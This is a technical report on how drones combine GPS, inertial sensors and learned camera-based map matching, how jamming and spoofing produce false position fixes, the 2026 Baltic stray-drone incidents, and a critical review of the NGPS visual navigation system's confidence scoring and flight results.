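# Failure modes of learned visual navigation used alongside GPS under spoofing and jamming

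## How drones combine satellite, inertial and camera positioning

A drone that flies on its own needs a running estimate of its position, velocity and heading. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) describes GPS as the only navigation source that most small drones use to follow waypoints, stay inside permitted airspace and return home. This dependence is a weakness because radio noise can drown out the satellite signals and a transmitter on the ground can imitate them. Designers therefore add motion sensors, cameras and, increasingly, neural networks, and combine them in software that produces one position estimate. The combined system is a hybrid navigation stack. A learned component is any part of the stack whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a network that matches camera images to a satellite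 photograph.

Adding a camera reduces the risk from jamming and spoofing but shifts some of it to the learned component, which estimates position from images. When satellite signals are jammed or spoofed, the aircraft's position depends largely on that component, and a network that mistakes one field for another outputs a wrong position in the same format as a correct one. Whether the rest of the navigation system can detect the error depends on what each source measures and how the software combines the measurements.

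### Position from satellites

GNSS (global navigation satellite system) is the general term for GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts, which all work on the same principle. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time of transmission. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. Three distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect, but receivers use cheap, less accurate clocks, and a timing error of one microsecond amounts to 300 metres. As IEEE's *Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* explains, the receiver therefore uses at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock offset together.

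Other errors remain in the measured distances. *Detecting and Mitigating Attacks on GPS Devices* (Burbank, Greene and Kaabouch, 2024) lists delays in the upper and lower atmosphere, reflections from buildings and residual clock errors among them. In good conditions, well-designed receivers are accurate to within 3 metres horizontally and 5 metres vertically 95% of the time, according to a US Department of Defense standard quoted in the paper. Errors can be much larger among tall buildings, and one urban study in the paper's review concluded that applications should allow for an error of at least 28 metres.

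The receiver reports each position with measures of its quality, such as the number of satellites in use and an estimated standard deviation. PX4, an open-source autopilot, starts using satellite data only after these measures have met its minimum requirements for a set time, ten seconds by default. The requirements include at least six satellites and a reported horizontal standard deviation below 3 metres. Such checks screen out poor reception but do not establish that the signals came from satellites.

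### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming is radio noise that stops a receiver from using satellite signals. It takes little power, because the signals reach the ground at about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, and a faulty transmitter can cause the same effect by accident. Burbank and colleagues describe a monitoring campaign at eleven sites in seven European countries, where researchers recorded more than 5,000 interference events in two months of 2016. The researchers classed over 1,000 as significant, with position errors of hundreds of metres or a complete loss of GPS near the receivers, and attributed many of the events to accidental interference. A jammed receiver usually gives either no position or one whose quality figures are visibly much worse.

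Spoofing means sending false satellite signals that make a receiver report a wrong position. Burbank and colleagues note that civil GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver that locks on to false ones processes them as usual and can report a wrong position with good quality figures. They cite experiments in 2013 and 2014 in which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a ship, which zigzagged while its autopilot reported a straight course. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* warns pilots of "hazardously misleading" position and time information, and adds that the effects can be delayed and can persist after the spoofing ends.

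Jamming and spoofing overlap in practice. According to Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a spoofer that only partially captures a receiver has effects much like jamming, while full capture that goes undetected produces misleading guidance. An aircraft that loses its satellite position near a spoofer is in one sense better off than one that unknowingly follows a false position, because its software can react to the loss.

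### Inertial drift and visual-inertial odometry

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes. From a known starting point, software adds up the measured accelerations to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position. This requires no outside signal, so jamming does not affect it. However, the position estimate drifts as measurement errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error *b* produces a position error of ½*b*t² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the estimate is 18 metres off after a minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Small errors in orientation have a similar effect. If the software has the drone's tilt wrong by a tenth of a degree, it misreads part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.017 metres per second squared.

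Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) uses a camera to slow the drift. The software picks out distinctive points in the image, such as the corner of a roof, follows them from frame to frame, and finds the camera motion that best explains how they moved. The IMU provides the scale, which a single camera can't measure because a short flight past a small scene and a long flight past a large one can produce identical pictures. The camera images also let the software estimate and subtract the IMU's errors. The combined position error grows with the distance flown, but far more slowly than the error of the IMU alone.

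Position error still grows with visual-inertial odometry (VIO), because VIO estimates only how far the aircraft has moved since it started. An error made in the third minute stays in the estimate for the rest of the flight, unless the drone returns to a place it has already seen and the software recognises it. *Not Losing Your Way* (D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) calls VIO the prevailing way to localise drones without satellites. It also reports that over surfaces with little texture or repetitive patterns, or in bad light, the software finds too few usable points and the error can grow without limit.

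Their remedy is to add texture. A drone inspecting a tunnel drops small markers on the floor or dabs marks on the wall with a sponge, and then tracks those. In corridor tests, with five runs per configuration, this cut the position error by about 35% compared with plain VIO. A drone high over a snowfield cannot mark the ground this way, but the test that triggers the marking could be useful there too. The software computes how much information the tracked points carry about position in each direction, and raises a flag when the amount falls below a threshold. A VIO system can therefore detect from its own data that it is running out of features to track. The formula uses the geometry of the points and their assumed noise, but not how well the observed points agree with the prediction, so it measures how much evidence the filter has without checking whether that evidence is correct.

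### Map matching

To remove accumulated drift, a drone needs a fix, which is a measurement of its absolute position (its coordinates on the Earth). It can get a fix from satellites or from map matching, which compares the camera image with a georeferenced map or satellite photograph. Cruise missiles of the 1980s already corrected their course by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The error of a map-matching fix depends on whether the software found the right place, not on how far the drone has flown.

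The map search commonly has two stages. Place retrieval compares the whole camera image with many map tiles and picks the most likely match. Image matching then pairs individual points in the image with points in that tile, and the geometry of the pairs gives the position. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) uses this pipeline without relative positioning. More often, designers combine absolute and relative positioning, and *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) reports that inertial odometry usually anchors the estimate between visual fixes. The methods divide the work this way because they run at different rates. For example, *NGPS* (Sharma, 2026) describes a complete system that runs map matching once or twice a second, visual-inertial odometry (VIO) 10 to 20 times, and the inertial measurement unit (IMU) 100 to 200 times.

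Odometry error grows gradually, but a map matcher can be right to within a few metres in one frame and wrong by a kilometre in the next, because two places look alike (perceptual aliasing) or because the ground has changed since the satellite image was taken. More flying does not always help when the ground has changed. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* points out that exploration cannot recover information the map never contained.

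### Where the learned components enter

Camera positioning does not strictly need machine learning. Older methods find and describe points in an image using rules that engineers designed by hand, and one of them, SIFT, is still widely used. Some neural networks now detect these points and compute the numerical descriptions that software uses to recognise them again. Others match points between two images, retrieve the most likely map tile, or estimate the camera's motion from successive frames. According to one survey that Burbank and colleagues review, learned methods tolerate changing light better and are better at recognising moving objects.

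*Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski, 2026) compared recent matchers on synthetic footage from a downward-facing camera. RoMa, a learned matcher, gave the best results, but SIFT, an older hand-designed method, beat some of the other recent methods. The synthetic footage probably leaves out some conditions in which learned or hand-designed matchers would do worse.

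A network can also replace several stages at once. *SatFix* (2026) takes a slanted drone image or short clip and a satellite picture of the region, and outputs the camera's position and heading on that picture. The method assumes that the drone is inside the region. If it is not, any position the network outputs will be wrong.

The most fully learned approach is a policy, a network that turns images directly into flight commands. Developers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in simulation and the training program adjusts it to favor those that score well. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* notes that reinforcement-learned methods for finding a target from the air need training for each environment and lack an explicit representation of uncertainty. If the network never produces a position, there is also a safety problem,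 because the drone has no camera-based position to check against its other sensors.

When a learned component produces an absolute position, the autopilot receives very little other information with it. PX4's *AuxGlobalPosition (UORB message)* defines the format in which an outside system, such as visual navigation, sends that position. The message holds latitude, longitude, altitude, a time, a label for the type of source, and standard deviations for the horizontal and vertical position. It has no field for the image, the runner-up location, or the reason the matcher preferred one place to another. The autopilot can therefore judge the reliability of a particular match only from the standard deviations.

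### The Kalman filter

Some form of Kalman filter usually combines the sources, alternating between two steps. The prediction step moves the old estimate forward using the measured motion, which increases the filter's stated uncertainty. The update step corrects the prediction with a new measurement, which reduces that uncertainty. PX4's filter tracks 24 quantities this way, including position, velocity, orientation and wind. It uses the IMU only for prediction, while satellites, cameras and other sensors supply the measurements for the updates.

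One coordinate is enough to show the arithmetic. Let *x* be the predicted distance east of the take-off point and *P* the variance of that prediction, which is the square of its standard deviation. Let *z* be a fix and *R* its variance. The update is:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K(z − x)

new variance = (1 − K)P

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the fix. It is close to 1 when the fix is much more precise than the prediction, and close to 0 when the fix is much less precise. In the full filter, each variance becomes a covariance matrix, which also records how errors in different quantities are correlated.

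If a prediction has a standard deviation of 5 metres and a fix has one of 2 metres, then P = 25 and R = 4 square metres. This gives K = 25/29, or 0.86, and a standard deviation of 1.9 metres after the update. The formula for the new variance does not include the fix *z*, so the standard deviation falls to 1.9 metres whether the fix agrees with the prediction to the centimetre or differs from it by 20 metres. The new variance depends on P and R, and the update does not correct either of them if it is wrong.

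### The innovation gate

Autopilots therefore test a measurement before they use it. The difference z − x is the innovation. If the errors of the prediction and of the fix are independent, their variances add, and the innovation should have a standard deviation of √(P + R). The innovation gate accepts the fix if

|z − x| / √(P + R)

is below a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. With the numbers above, √29 is 5.4 metres, so a disagreement of 20 metres amounts to 3.7 standard deviations. A gate of 3 rejects that fix. A gate of 5 accepts it, and the estimate jumps by 17 metres.

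PX4's *estimator::parameters Struct Reference*, which seems to describe an older release, lists a default gate of 5 standard deviations for position from GPS and from vision, and 3 for velocity from vision. The advantage of a wide gate is that it rejects fewer good measurements. If errors follow the normal distribution and the stated variances are correct, a gate of 3 rejects about one sound fix in 370, or one every three minutes at two fixes a second. A gate of 5 rejects fewer than one in a million. Real errors have more outliers than the normal distribution predicts, so both gates are likely to reject more sound fixes than these figures suggest.

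The gate also widens while the drone has no fix, because P grows and the tolerated disagreement grows with it. Suppose the standard deviation of the prediction has risen from 5 to 20 metres. A gate of 5 then accepts a fix of the same stated quality up to 100 metres from the prediction, compared with 27 metres before. This widening is justified, because the prediction has become less accurate, but it leaves the protection weakest after a long stretch without satellites, when the drone most needs a fix from its camera.

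When a filter rejects a measurement, either the measurement or the filter's own prediction could be wrong. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes how ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, handles this. The filter ignores a GPS position that lies too far from the inertial prediction, but if the disagreement lasts, usually for about 7 seconds, it resets its position and velocity to those from GPS. This is sensible for a brief glitch or a filter that has itself gone wrong, but if a spoofer keeps transmitting, the filter adopts the false position after a short delay. A separate failsafe monitors the size of the disagreements in compass, position and velocity. If two of the three stay above a threshold for one second, the default response in modes that need GPS is to land. ArduPilot shows the log of one such event, in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, corrupted the GPS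 data and the vehicle switched to landing.

PX4's default mode assumes that satellite positioning is generally reliable. If the satellite position disagrees with the filter's estimate for long enough, and no other source of horizontal position is in use, the filter resets its horizontal position to the satellite position. If an operator switches satellite positioning on mid-flight while the data are faulty, the estimate resets to the false position, which the documentation calls "potentially dangerous". The alternative, dead-reckoning mode, resets only if the filter has no other source of position or velocity. Neither mode can detect false satellite data at start-up, because there is no earlier estimate to compare them with, so the operator has to notice the wrong position on the map and correct it by hand.

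In the default mode, then, a working map matcher corrects drift, and its presence also keeps the autopilot from eventually accepting a persistent false satellite position. This is a strong argument for a second source of absolute position, but it also makes the autopilot depend heavily on the matcher being right.

### A missing fix, a noisy fix and a false fix

The three kinds of bad fix need different defences. The simplest is a missing fix, which occurs when the receiver is jammed or the matcher finds no match. The drone then navigates with VIO or the IMU alone, and both its error and the filter's reported uncertainty grow. If the filter's model of drift is roughly correct, the reported uncertainty remains a fair guide to the actual error, and the autopilot can slow down, climb or land before the error becomes dangerous.

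A noisy fix has a large error and a stated variance that reflects it. Suppose the prediction above is exactly right and a fix arrives that is 20 metres off, with an accurately stated standard deviation of 10 metres. Then R = 100 and K = 0.2. The fix differs from the prediction by 1.8 standard deviations, so either gate accepts it, and the estimate moves by 4 metres. The reported standard deviation after the update is 4.5 metres, which is about the size of the resulting error. The filter is designed for such measurements, and over a run of them, independent errors would average out.

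If the same fix, still 20 metres off, has a stated standard deviation of 2 metres, a filter with a gate of 5 standard deviations accepts it. The position estimate is then 17 metres off, but the filter reports a standard deviation of 1.9 metres, which is lower than before the fix. If the mission cannot tolerate an error of 17 metres, the aircraft is in danger even though its reported uncertainty has fallen. Such a fix is called a false fix, meaning one that the system accepts although its error exceeds the tolerable limit. That limit depends on the operation. An error of 20 metres may be harmless in cruise over open country but fatal beside a building.

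The error is also hard to undo. If a correct fix with the same stated precision arrives a moment later, it differs from the corrupted estimate by 17 metres. Because the filter's estimated uncertainty has become so small, that difference is now 6.3 standard deviations, and the filter rejects the fix under the same 5-standard-deviation gate that accepted the false one. Another fix with the original error would differ by less than 3 metres and pass easily.

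PX4's documentation lists two kinds of observation fault, loss of data and an excessive innovation. The innovation is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction. A false fix that passes the innovation check fits neither category, so the filter logs it as an ordinary measurement. To catch it, a system needs something from outside the filter update, either an independent source of position, a matcher that returns no position when a match is doubtful, or an error bound that allows for undetected faults, which aviation calls a protection level. The first two can turn a false fix into a missing one, which a drone can tolerate while its odometry stays accurate enough.

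## Stray drones in the Baltic region and the case for a second position source

During 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to targets in north-western Russia repeatedly flew into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. Officials in several of these countries blame Russian interference with satellite navigation. The incidents show the harm an aircraft can do when it cannot determine its position, and strengthen the argument for giving drones a second source of position, usually a camera. How much a camera would have helped depends on why the drones strayed, which investigators have only partly established.

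### The incidents

The year's first cluster of stray drones came in late March. On 23 March a drone crashed in south-eastern Lithuania, close to Belarus, and Lithuanian authorities confirmed that it was Ukrainian, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*. Two days later Ukraine attacked the Russian oil port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres from the Auvere power plant in north-eastern Estonia. At 3:43 that morning a drone hit the plant's chimney and exploded, but nobody was injured and the electricity system kept running. Another drone crashed in the Krāslava region of Latvia the same day. The Latvian National Armed Forces' *Work at the site of the crashed drone in Latvia* (2026) states that the drone was Ukrainian and flew in from Russia.

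On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in southern Finland. Police found an unexploded warhead in one, and Ukraine apologised, as Inayatullah reported in *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (2026). By the end of April Finland had found four drones.

The incident with the largest political effect was in Latvia, where two drones crossed from Russia on 7 May and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four empty tanks, and the defence minister resigned three days later, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on a NATO mission shot down a drone over central Estonia.

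The flights continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova reported at least four stray drones on the night of 10 to 11 November, when all three Baltic states told residents to take shelter (*Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). One entered Lithuania from Belarus, crossed into Poland after about five minutes, turned back and flew north across most of Lithuania. Fighter jets tried and failed to shoot it down (Daily Baltic, *NATO jets track drone across Lithuania but cannot shoot it down*, 2026). Latvia and Estonia raised further alerts on 27 November. Latvia's military did not identify the origin of the drone it detected that night (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026).

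Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), published on 2 December, quotes Estonian Defence Minister Martin Herem's running total of 39 entries on 12 days, with six drones fallen on Estonian territory. The article gives locations for only five of the six. The sixth may be a drone with five kilograms of explosives that probably crashed on 3 June, described in TASR's *V Estónsku našli havarovaný dron s piatimi kilogramami výbušnín* (2026).

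The true number of entries is probably higher than 39. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and nobody knows when the drone whose wreckage was found near Aakre in August arrived. Herem also said that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in the same period, which would put the share that entered Estonia below 2%. This share does not measure how often their navigation failed, because Estonia's count excludes drones that lost their position and crashed in Russia or in the sea.

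### Competing explanations

Ukraine's government says Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Höller reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed the Rēzekne drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them. A ministry spokesperson made the same accusation in the Kyiv Independent. Steering the drones deliberately would require spoofing, because jamming doesn't supply a false position.

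There is little public evidence that Russia is deliberately steering the drones. In May, Britain's Telegraph reported that Russia might be using a powerful transmitter in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. According to BB.LV's *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), that report lacked a full set of technical evidence, such as signal recordings, flight paths and analysis of debris. In *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, the analyst Marek Kohv calls claims of systematic redirection "likely exaggerated" and finds navigation errors caused by electronic disruption more plausible. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, most reports point to spoofing, but it is unclear whether Russia intended the intrusions or caused them as a by-product of defending its own sites.

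The firmest official finding comes from Finland, where police and border guards concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, threw all four drones off course, as Lehto reported in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026). The wind was blowing almost from the south, according to *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs*.

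A drone without a satellite position can still hold its compass heading and airspeed, but it can't use either to correct for wind because neither includes the movement of the air. A crosswind of 10 metres per second carries such a drone 36 kilometres sideways in an hour, and a south wind over the Gulf pushes it towards Finland. Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) would measure this sideways motion.

Estonian officials have considered more possible causes. In March the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces thought Russian electronic warfare had probably contributed. In December Herem listed human or technical errors in setting the routes, as well as electronic or physical interference by Russian air defences. Meduza's *Last week Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania* (2026) quotes a Latvian general who likewise said the March drones had either gone off course or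 met electronic warfare.

Russia has claimed that the Baltic states opened their airspace to the attacks. Kohv calls the claim implausible because NATO members could not make such an arrangement without the alliance's consent. Ukraine has told Estonia that it did not plan routes through Estonian airspace, and Herem says the surviving drone parts do not contradict this.

Investigators have learned more from wreckage about where the drones came from than about why they strayed. Even the origin is sometimes uncertain. Estonian prosecutors closed the Auvere case in October because the explosion had left too little of the drone to identify, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026), although Herem's December list includes it among the Ukrainian drones. Investigators of an earlier crash, in Estonia's Tartu County in August 2025, had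 debris, explosive residue and a probable course. They concluded that the evidence indicated a Ukrainian drone but could not determine whose actions had brought it there, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*.

A log of the flight would be much more informative. If the drone had been jammed, the log would show the receiver losing its position or reporting very poor quality. If it had been spoofed, the log would show a continuous satellite position that disagreed with the motion sensors. If the route had been set incorrectly, the log would show the drone accurately following that route into the wrong country. The official findings, as reported, do not mention a log.

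Flight paths are weaker evidence. The Tartu County drone flew a straight course, as would an aircraft holding its heading without a position or one following a mistaken route. The November drone that turned back from Poland is harder to explain by wind and a fixed heading. It may have been steering by a position that kept changing, or its control system may have been damaged. A drone also entered Estonia that night after crossing Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem said there was no confirmed explanation for it.

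### Whether the drones carried visual navigation

Officials have not publicly established whether any of these drones carried visual navigation. The head of Finnish defence intelligence, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*, said only that jamming could divert a drone "if" it was using GPS. The incidents are therefore evidence of the harm caused by losing position, but none is known to involve a failure of learned vision.

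The one public suggestion that AI played a part came from Latvian military experts, who said it might help explain why two drones crashed near the same oil facility in Rēzekne, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones*. It is unclear whether they meant software in the drones or in Russian electronic warfare systems. If an image-recognition network aboard the drones had mistaken Latvian oil tanks for Russian ones, this would be a case of perceptual aliasing. But two drones with the same route and the same false satellite position could also reach the same place without any learned component.

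### Interference with aircraft and ships

The interference also affects civilian traffic. Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, reports in *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) that aircraft cruising at 10 kilometres over southern and central Finland encounter interference every day. Its monitoring stations have recorded clearly more interference since February 2026, with a peak in March, and have also detected spoofing. Part of the increase comes from improvements to the monitoring system, so the figures for different years are not directly comparable. The agency traces the interference to Russia and links it to jamming that protects important Russian sites, but says it cannot determine intent from its measurements.

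Official counts are a poor guide to the trend in interference with aircraft. Over Finland, interference was rare before March 2022 but has occurred daily in the south since January 2024. In May 2024, Traficom changed its reporting criteria because interference had become so common that reporting every incident added nothing, and the number of reports fell. Public maps based on aircraft data provide an unofficial measure. In May 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, these maps put the areas around Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad in their worst category, where more than 10% of passing aircraft had detected interference in the previous 24 hours.

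Hardly anyone reported GPS interference in Finnish waters before 2024. Most of the later reports come from professional crews near the busy ports of Kotka and Hamina, which are close to Russia. Finland and Estonia have since issued a joint navigational warning for the Gulf of Finland, according to Traficom.

On the ground, terrain, vegetation and buildings quickly weaken the interference, so satellite positioning mostly works as usual. The agency received five reports of interference on the ground in 2024 and found another cause in every case. A wrong position near a known jammer can therefore have another cause, which is a reason to keep route errors among the possible explanations for the stray drones.

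Without GPS, airliners can use ground-based approach systems and ask air traffic control for help, and ships have radar and paper charts. A small drone often has only its inertial measurement unit (IMU).

### Why designers add cameras

A camera is an attractive second source because it does not depend on radio, so neither jamming nor spoofing changes its images. With a map stored on board, the drone can turn those images into a position without a satellite, ground station or data link during the flight. Cameras are also light and cheap, and many drones already carry one for their main task. An IMU good enough to hold a position for hours would be far heavier and more expensive.

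In 2026 the US Navy demonstrated a drone that flew mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot, according to its own account in Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). The drone used commercial-standard cameras, motion sensors and electronics. Its software recognises the ship's shape in the camera image, guides the approach, and predicts the rise and fall of the deck. The Navy presents the system as a replacement for radar landing systems that cost millions of dollars and take months to install. It describes the software as ready for operational testing and plans to extend it to larger aircraft.

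The demonstration supports a narrower conclusion than the headline suggests, because the drone can land knowing only its position relative to the ship, not its position on Earth. The ship is also a large and distinctive object against the water. The Navy's account does not cover how the drone navigates open sea before the ship comes into view, where a map matcher has nothing to match. It also omits the number of landings, the position errors and the failures.

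### Immunity to interference and immunity to error

The argument for a camera depends on bad satellite positions being the cause of the harm. Officials found that they were for the Finnish drones, and they likely were for many of the others. But a camera would not have prevented an error in route setting, since a better position estimate only makes an aircraft follow the wrong route more precisely. It also might not have saved a drone that air defences had damaged.

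The case for a second position source also assumes that interference cannot reach the camera's position estimate. Interference does not change the image, but it can sometimes affect the software that interprets it. A map matcher usually searches a limited region. If the software chooses that region from a spoofed satellite position, the matcher searches the wrong part of the map and may return a wrong place that seems to confirm the false signal. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event corrupts two sources assumed to be independent. Designers can reduce the risk by centring the search on an odometry estimate, as long as that estimate dates from before the spoofing began.

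The camera also needs a useful view, which would have been difficult to get on many of the Baltic flights. The Auvere drone struck before dawn. The November drone crossed Lithuania at night, in conditions that may have been bad enough to hamper the fighter jets. Other drones flew over Lake Peipus and the Gulf of Finland, where waves look alike and keep moving, which makes both map matching and VIO unreliable. A thermal camera works in the dark, but thick cloud blocks its view, and its images look different from the daylight photographs in most satellite maps. The drone over central Estonia in May flew at midday over land, where visual navigation would have been easier.

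Even in daylight over terrain that suits image matching, the system has to detect false position fixes from the matcher, because they can do more harm than the missing satellite fix that jamming usually causes. If the satellite and matched positions differ, at least one is wrong, but the difference alone does not show which. Odometry can show which while its own drift is still small compared with that difference.

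Even a low error rate per image may be too high. A matcher that runs twice a second makes 7,200 attempts an hour, so if one answer in a thousand were badly wrong but had a small stated error, the filter would receive about seven such answers every hour. These would probably come in clusters, because successive images show nearly the same ground and whatever caused one error is likely to cause another. The filter would then receive a series of false fixes that agree with one another.

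## NGPS: correcting drift by matching camera images to satellite images

NGPS shows how a map matcher can produce a false fix with a small stated error. Sharma, an independent researcher, presented the system in 2026 at IROS, a large robotics conference. The paper describes each step from camera image to autopilot and reports the errors on real flights. NGPS combines visual-inertial odometry (VIO) with map matching and takes no satellite positions as input.

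### From image to position

The camera points straight down from a stabilised mount. For each image, NGPS cuts a square search window, 300 pixels wide or about 90 metres on the ground, out of a stored Google Earth picture. To place the window, NGPS takes the last position the matcher returned and moves it forward by the filter's velocity times the time since that match. If the drone is flying east at 4 metres per second and the last match was a second ago, the new window lies 4 metres further east.

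Two neural networks then compare the camera image with the window. SuperPoint finds distinctive points in both images and describes the surroundings of each point with 256 numbers. LightGlue pairs up the points and gives each pair a confidence between 0 and 1. NGPS drops pairs below 0.5 and discards the camera image if fewer than 20 remain. An earlier prototype that used SIFT, the hand-designed method, generally failed when light or texture varied, according to Sharma's forum post *Transformer & Optimization Based High Altitude GPS-Denied Fusion*.

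NGPS then checks whether the matched pairs of points are geometrically consistent. If the ground is flat, a single transformation (a homography) maps every point in the camera image to its place in the satellite image. NGPS estimates this transformation with RANSAC, which repeatedly fits one to a few randomly chosen pairs, counts how many other pairs fit it, and keeps the best one. Pairs that land within five pixels of their predicted place are inliers, and NGPS ignores the rest. This works well against scattered mistakes, because wrong pairs rarely fit the same transformation by chance, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the pairs share. For example, if two rows of greenhouses look the same, the pairs can all fit one transformation perfectly and still place the drone over the wrong row.

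NGPS then projects the four corners of the camera image onto the satellite picture and takes their centre as the drone's position. It rejects the match if the implied rotation has changed by more than 30 degrees since the previous match, or has varied too much over the last three. Sharma describes no similar test for a sudden change in position.

The geometry also adds smaller errors. The centre of the image is directly below the drone only if the camera points straight down, and from 150 metres a tilt of one degree moves it 2.6 metres. A small tilt barely affects how well the drone and satellite images fit, so the matcher's quality measures would not reveal this error. *DSM-Free UAV Visual Localization via Latent-Depth Variable Projection and Structure-Adaptive Coupling* (2026) describes the flat-ground assumption as common in drone localisation and cites earlier findings that poor or missing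 elevation data noticeably reduces accuracy at low altitude. NGPS needs a height of at least about 40 metres for its view to resemble the satellite's.

### The confidence score

NGPS has to tell its Kalman filter how precise each match is. It computes a score from three quantities:

γ = 0.4r + 0.4c − 0.2 tanh(e/5)

Here *r* is the share of pairs that are inliers, *c* is LightGlue's average confidence in the accepted pairs, and *e* is the average distance in pixels between the inliers and their predicted positions. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a large *e* can lower the score by at most 0.2. NGPS keeps γ between 0.1 and 0.8 and gives each horizontal coordinate a variance of R = 1/γ² square metres.

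For example, a match with an inlier share of 0.9, an average confidence of 0.9 and an average distance of 1 pixel has a score of 0.36 + 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.68. The variance is then about 2.2 square metres, a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The standard deviation ranges from 1.25 metres for the best possible score to 10 metres for the worst, so NGPS never assigns more than 10 metres to a match it uses.

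All three inputs measure how well two images fit together, not whether the matcher has found the right place, and the formula doesn't use the match's position relative to the filter's prediction. When the place is right, a better fit usually means a more accurate position, so the score is useful. Sharma found that using the score instead of a fixed variance of 1 square metre on the same flights reduced the root-mean-square position error from 3.29 to 2.94 metres overall, and from 3.41 to 2.73 metres over farmland, where repetitive texture produced many low-confidence matches.

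That comparison probably overstates the score's benefit somewhat. The variance the score produces is never below 1.56 square metres, so every match got less weight than under the fixed scheme, which may account for part of the gain. A comparison with a larger fixed variance would have separated the effect of the score from the effect of giving all matches less weight.

The stated variances also look too small. Without odometry, the matcher's root-mean-square error was 4.46 metres. If that error is split evenly between the two coordinates, each has a variance of about 10 square metres, more than four times the figure in the illustration. A match would be assigned that variance only if its score fell to 0.32. Sharma reports neither the typical score nor a comparison of stated with actual errors, so it is hard to know how much the variances understate the error on average.

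### The five flights

Sharma measured the errors against RTK-GPS, satellite positioning corrected by a reference receiver, which was accurate here to about 2 centimetres. Satellite signals were therefore available during the tests, and the paper reports no flight under jamming or spoofing. The paper also does not make clear whether the autopilot steered by the NGPS position or by another source while NGPS ran alongside. This matters because, as *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* points out, an aircraft that steers by a wrong position leaves its route and takes its next images from unplanned locations.

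| Terrain | Height | Speed | Successful matches | Error, VIO alone | Error, fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban rooftops | 100 m | 3 m/s | 92.4% | 8.14 m | 1.82 m |
| Suburban | 80 m | 3 m/s | 90.8% | 9.67 m | 1.94 m |
| Farmland | 60 m | 4 m/s | 83.6% | 15.32 m | 2.73 m |
| Mixed | 100 m | 4 m/s | 89.7% | 8.89 m | 2.06 m |
| Urban and mixed | 150 m | 2 m/s | 78.3% | 11.23 m | 6.04 m |

The errors in the table are root-mean-square values. Over all five flights, the error was 10.37 metres for odometry alone (maximum 31.4), 4.46 metres for matching alone (maximum 9.84) and 2.94 metres for the two fused (maximum 6.87). The fused estimate is more accurate than either source because the matches remove the odometry's drift, while the odometry smooths out noise in the matches and covers the gaps between them. Overall, 87.0% of matches succeeded.

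The overall error of 2.94 metres is close to a plain average of the five flights, and weighting them by duration gives about 3.3 metres. For the flight at 150 metres, Sharma reports a mean error of 5.32 metres, a largest error of 6.87 metres and a root-mean-square error of 6.04 metres. These are only just compatible, and only if the error was nearly always either zero or close to 6.87 metres. One of the three numbers is probably wrong, so although the height clearly hurt accuracy, the size of the effect is less certain.

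Matching failed on 21.7% of frames at 150 metres, compared with an average of 10.4% on the lower flights. Sharma attributes this to each image covering more ground in less detail. The fixed search window may also contribute. From 150 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 170 metres wide, almost twice the width of the window, so much of the image would have nothing to match. Sharma lists windows of adjustable size as future work. Sharma also reports that NGPS does worse over low-texture ground and when the satellite images are outdated.

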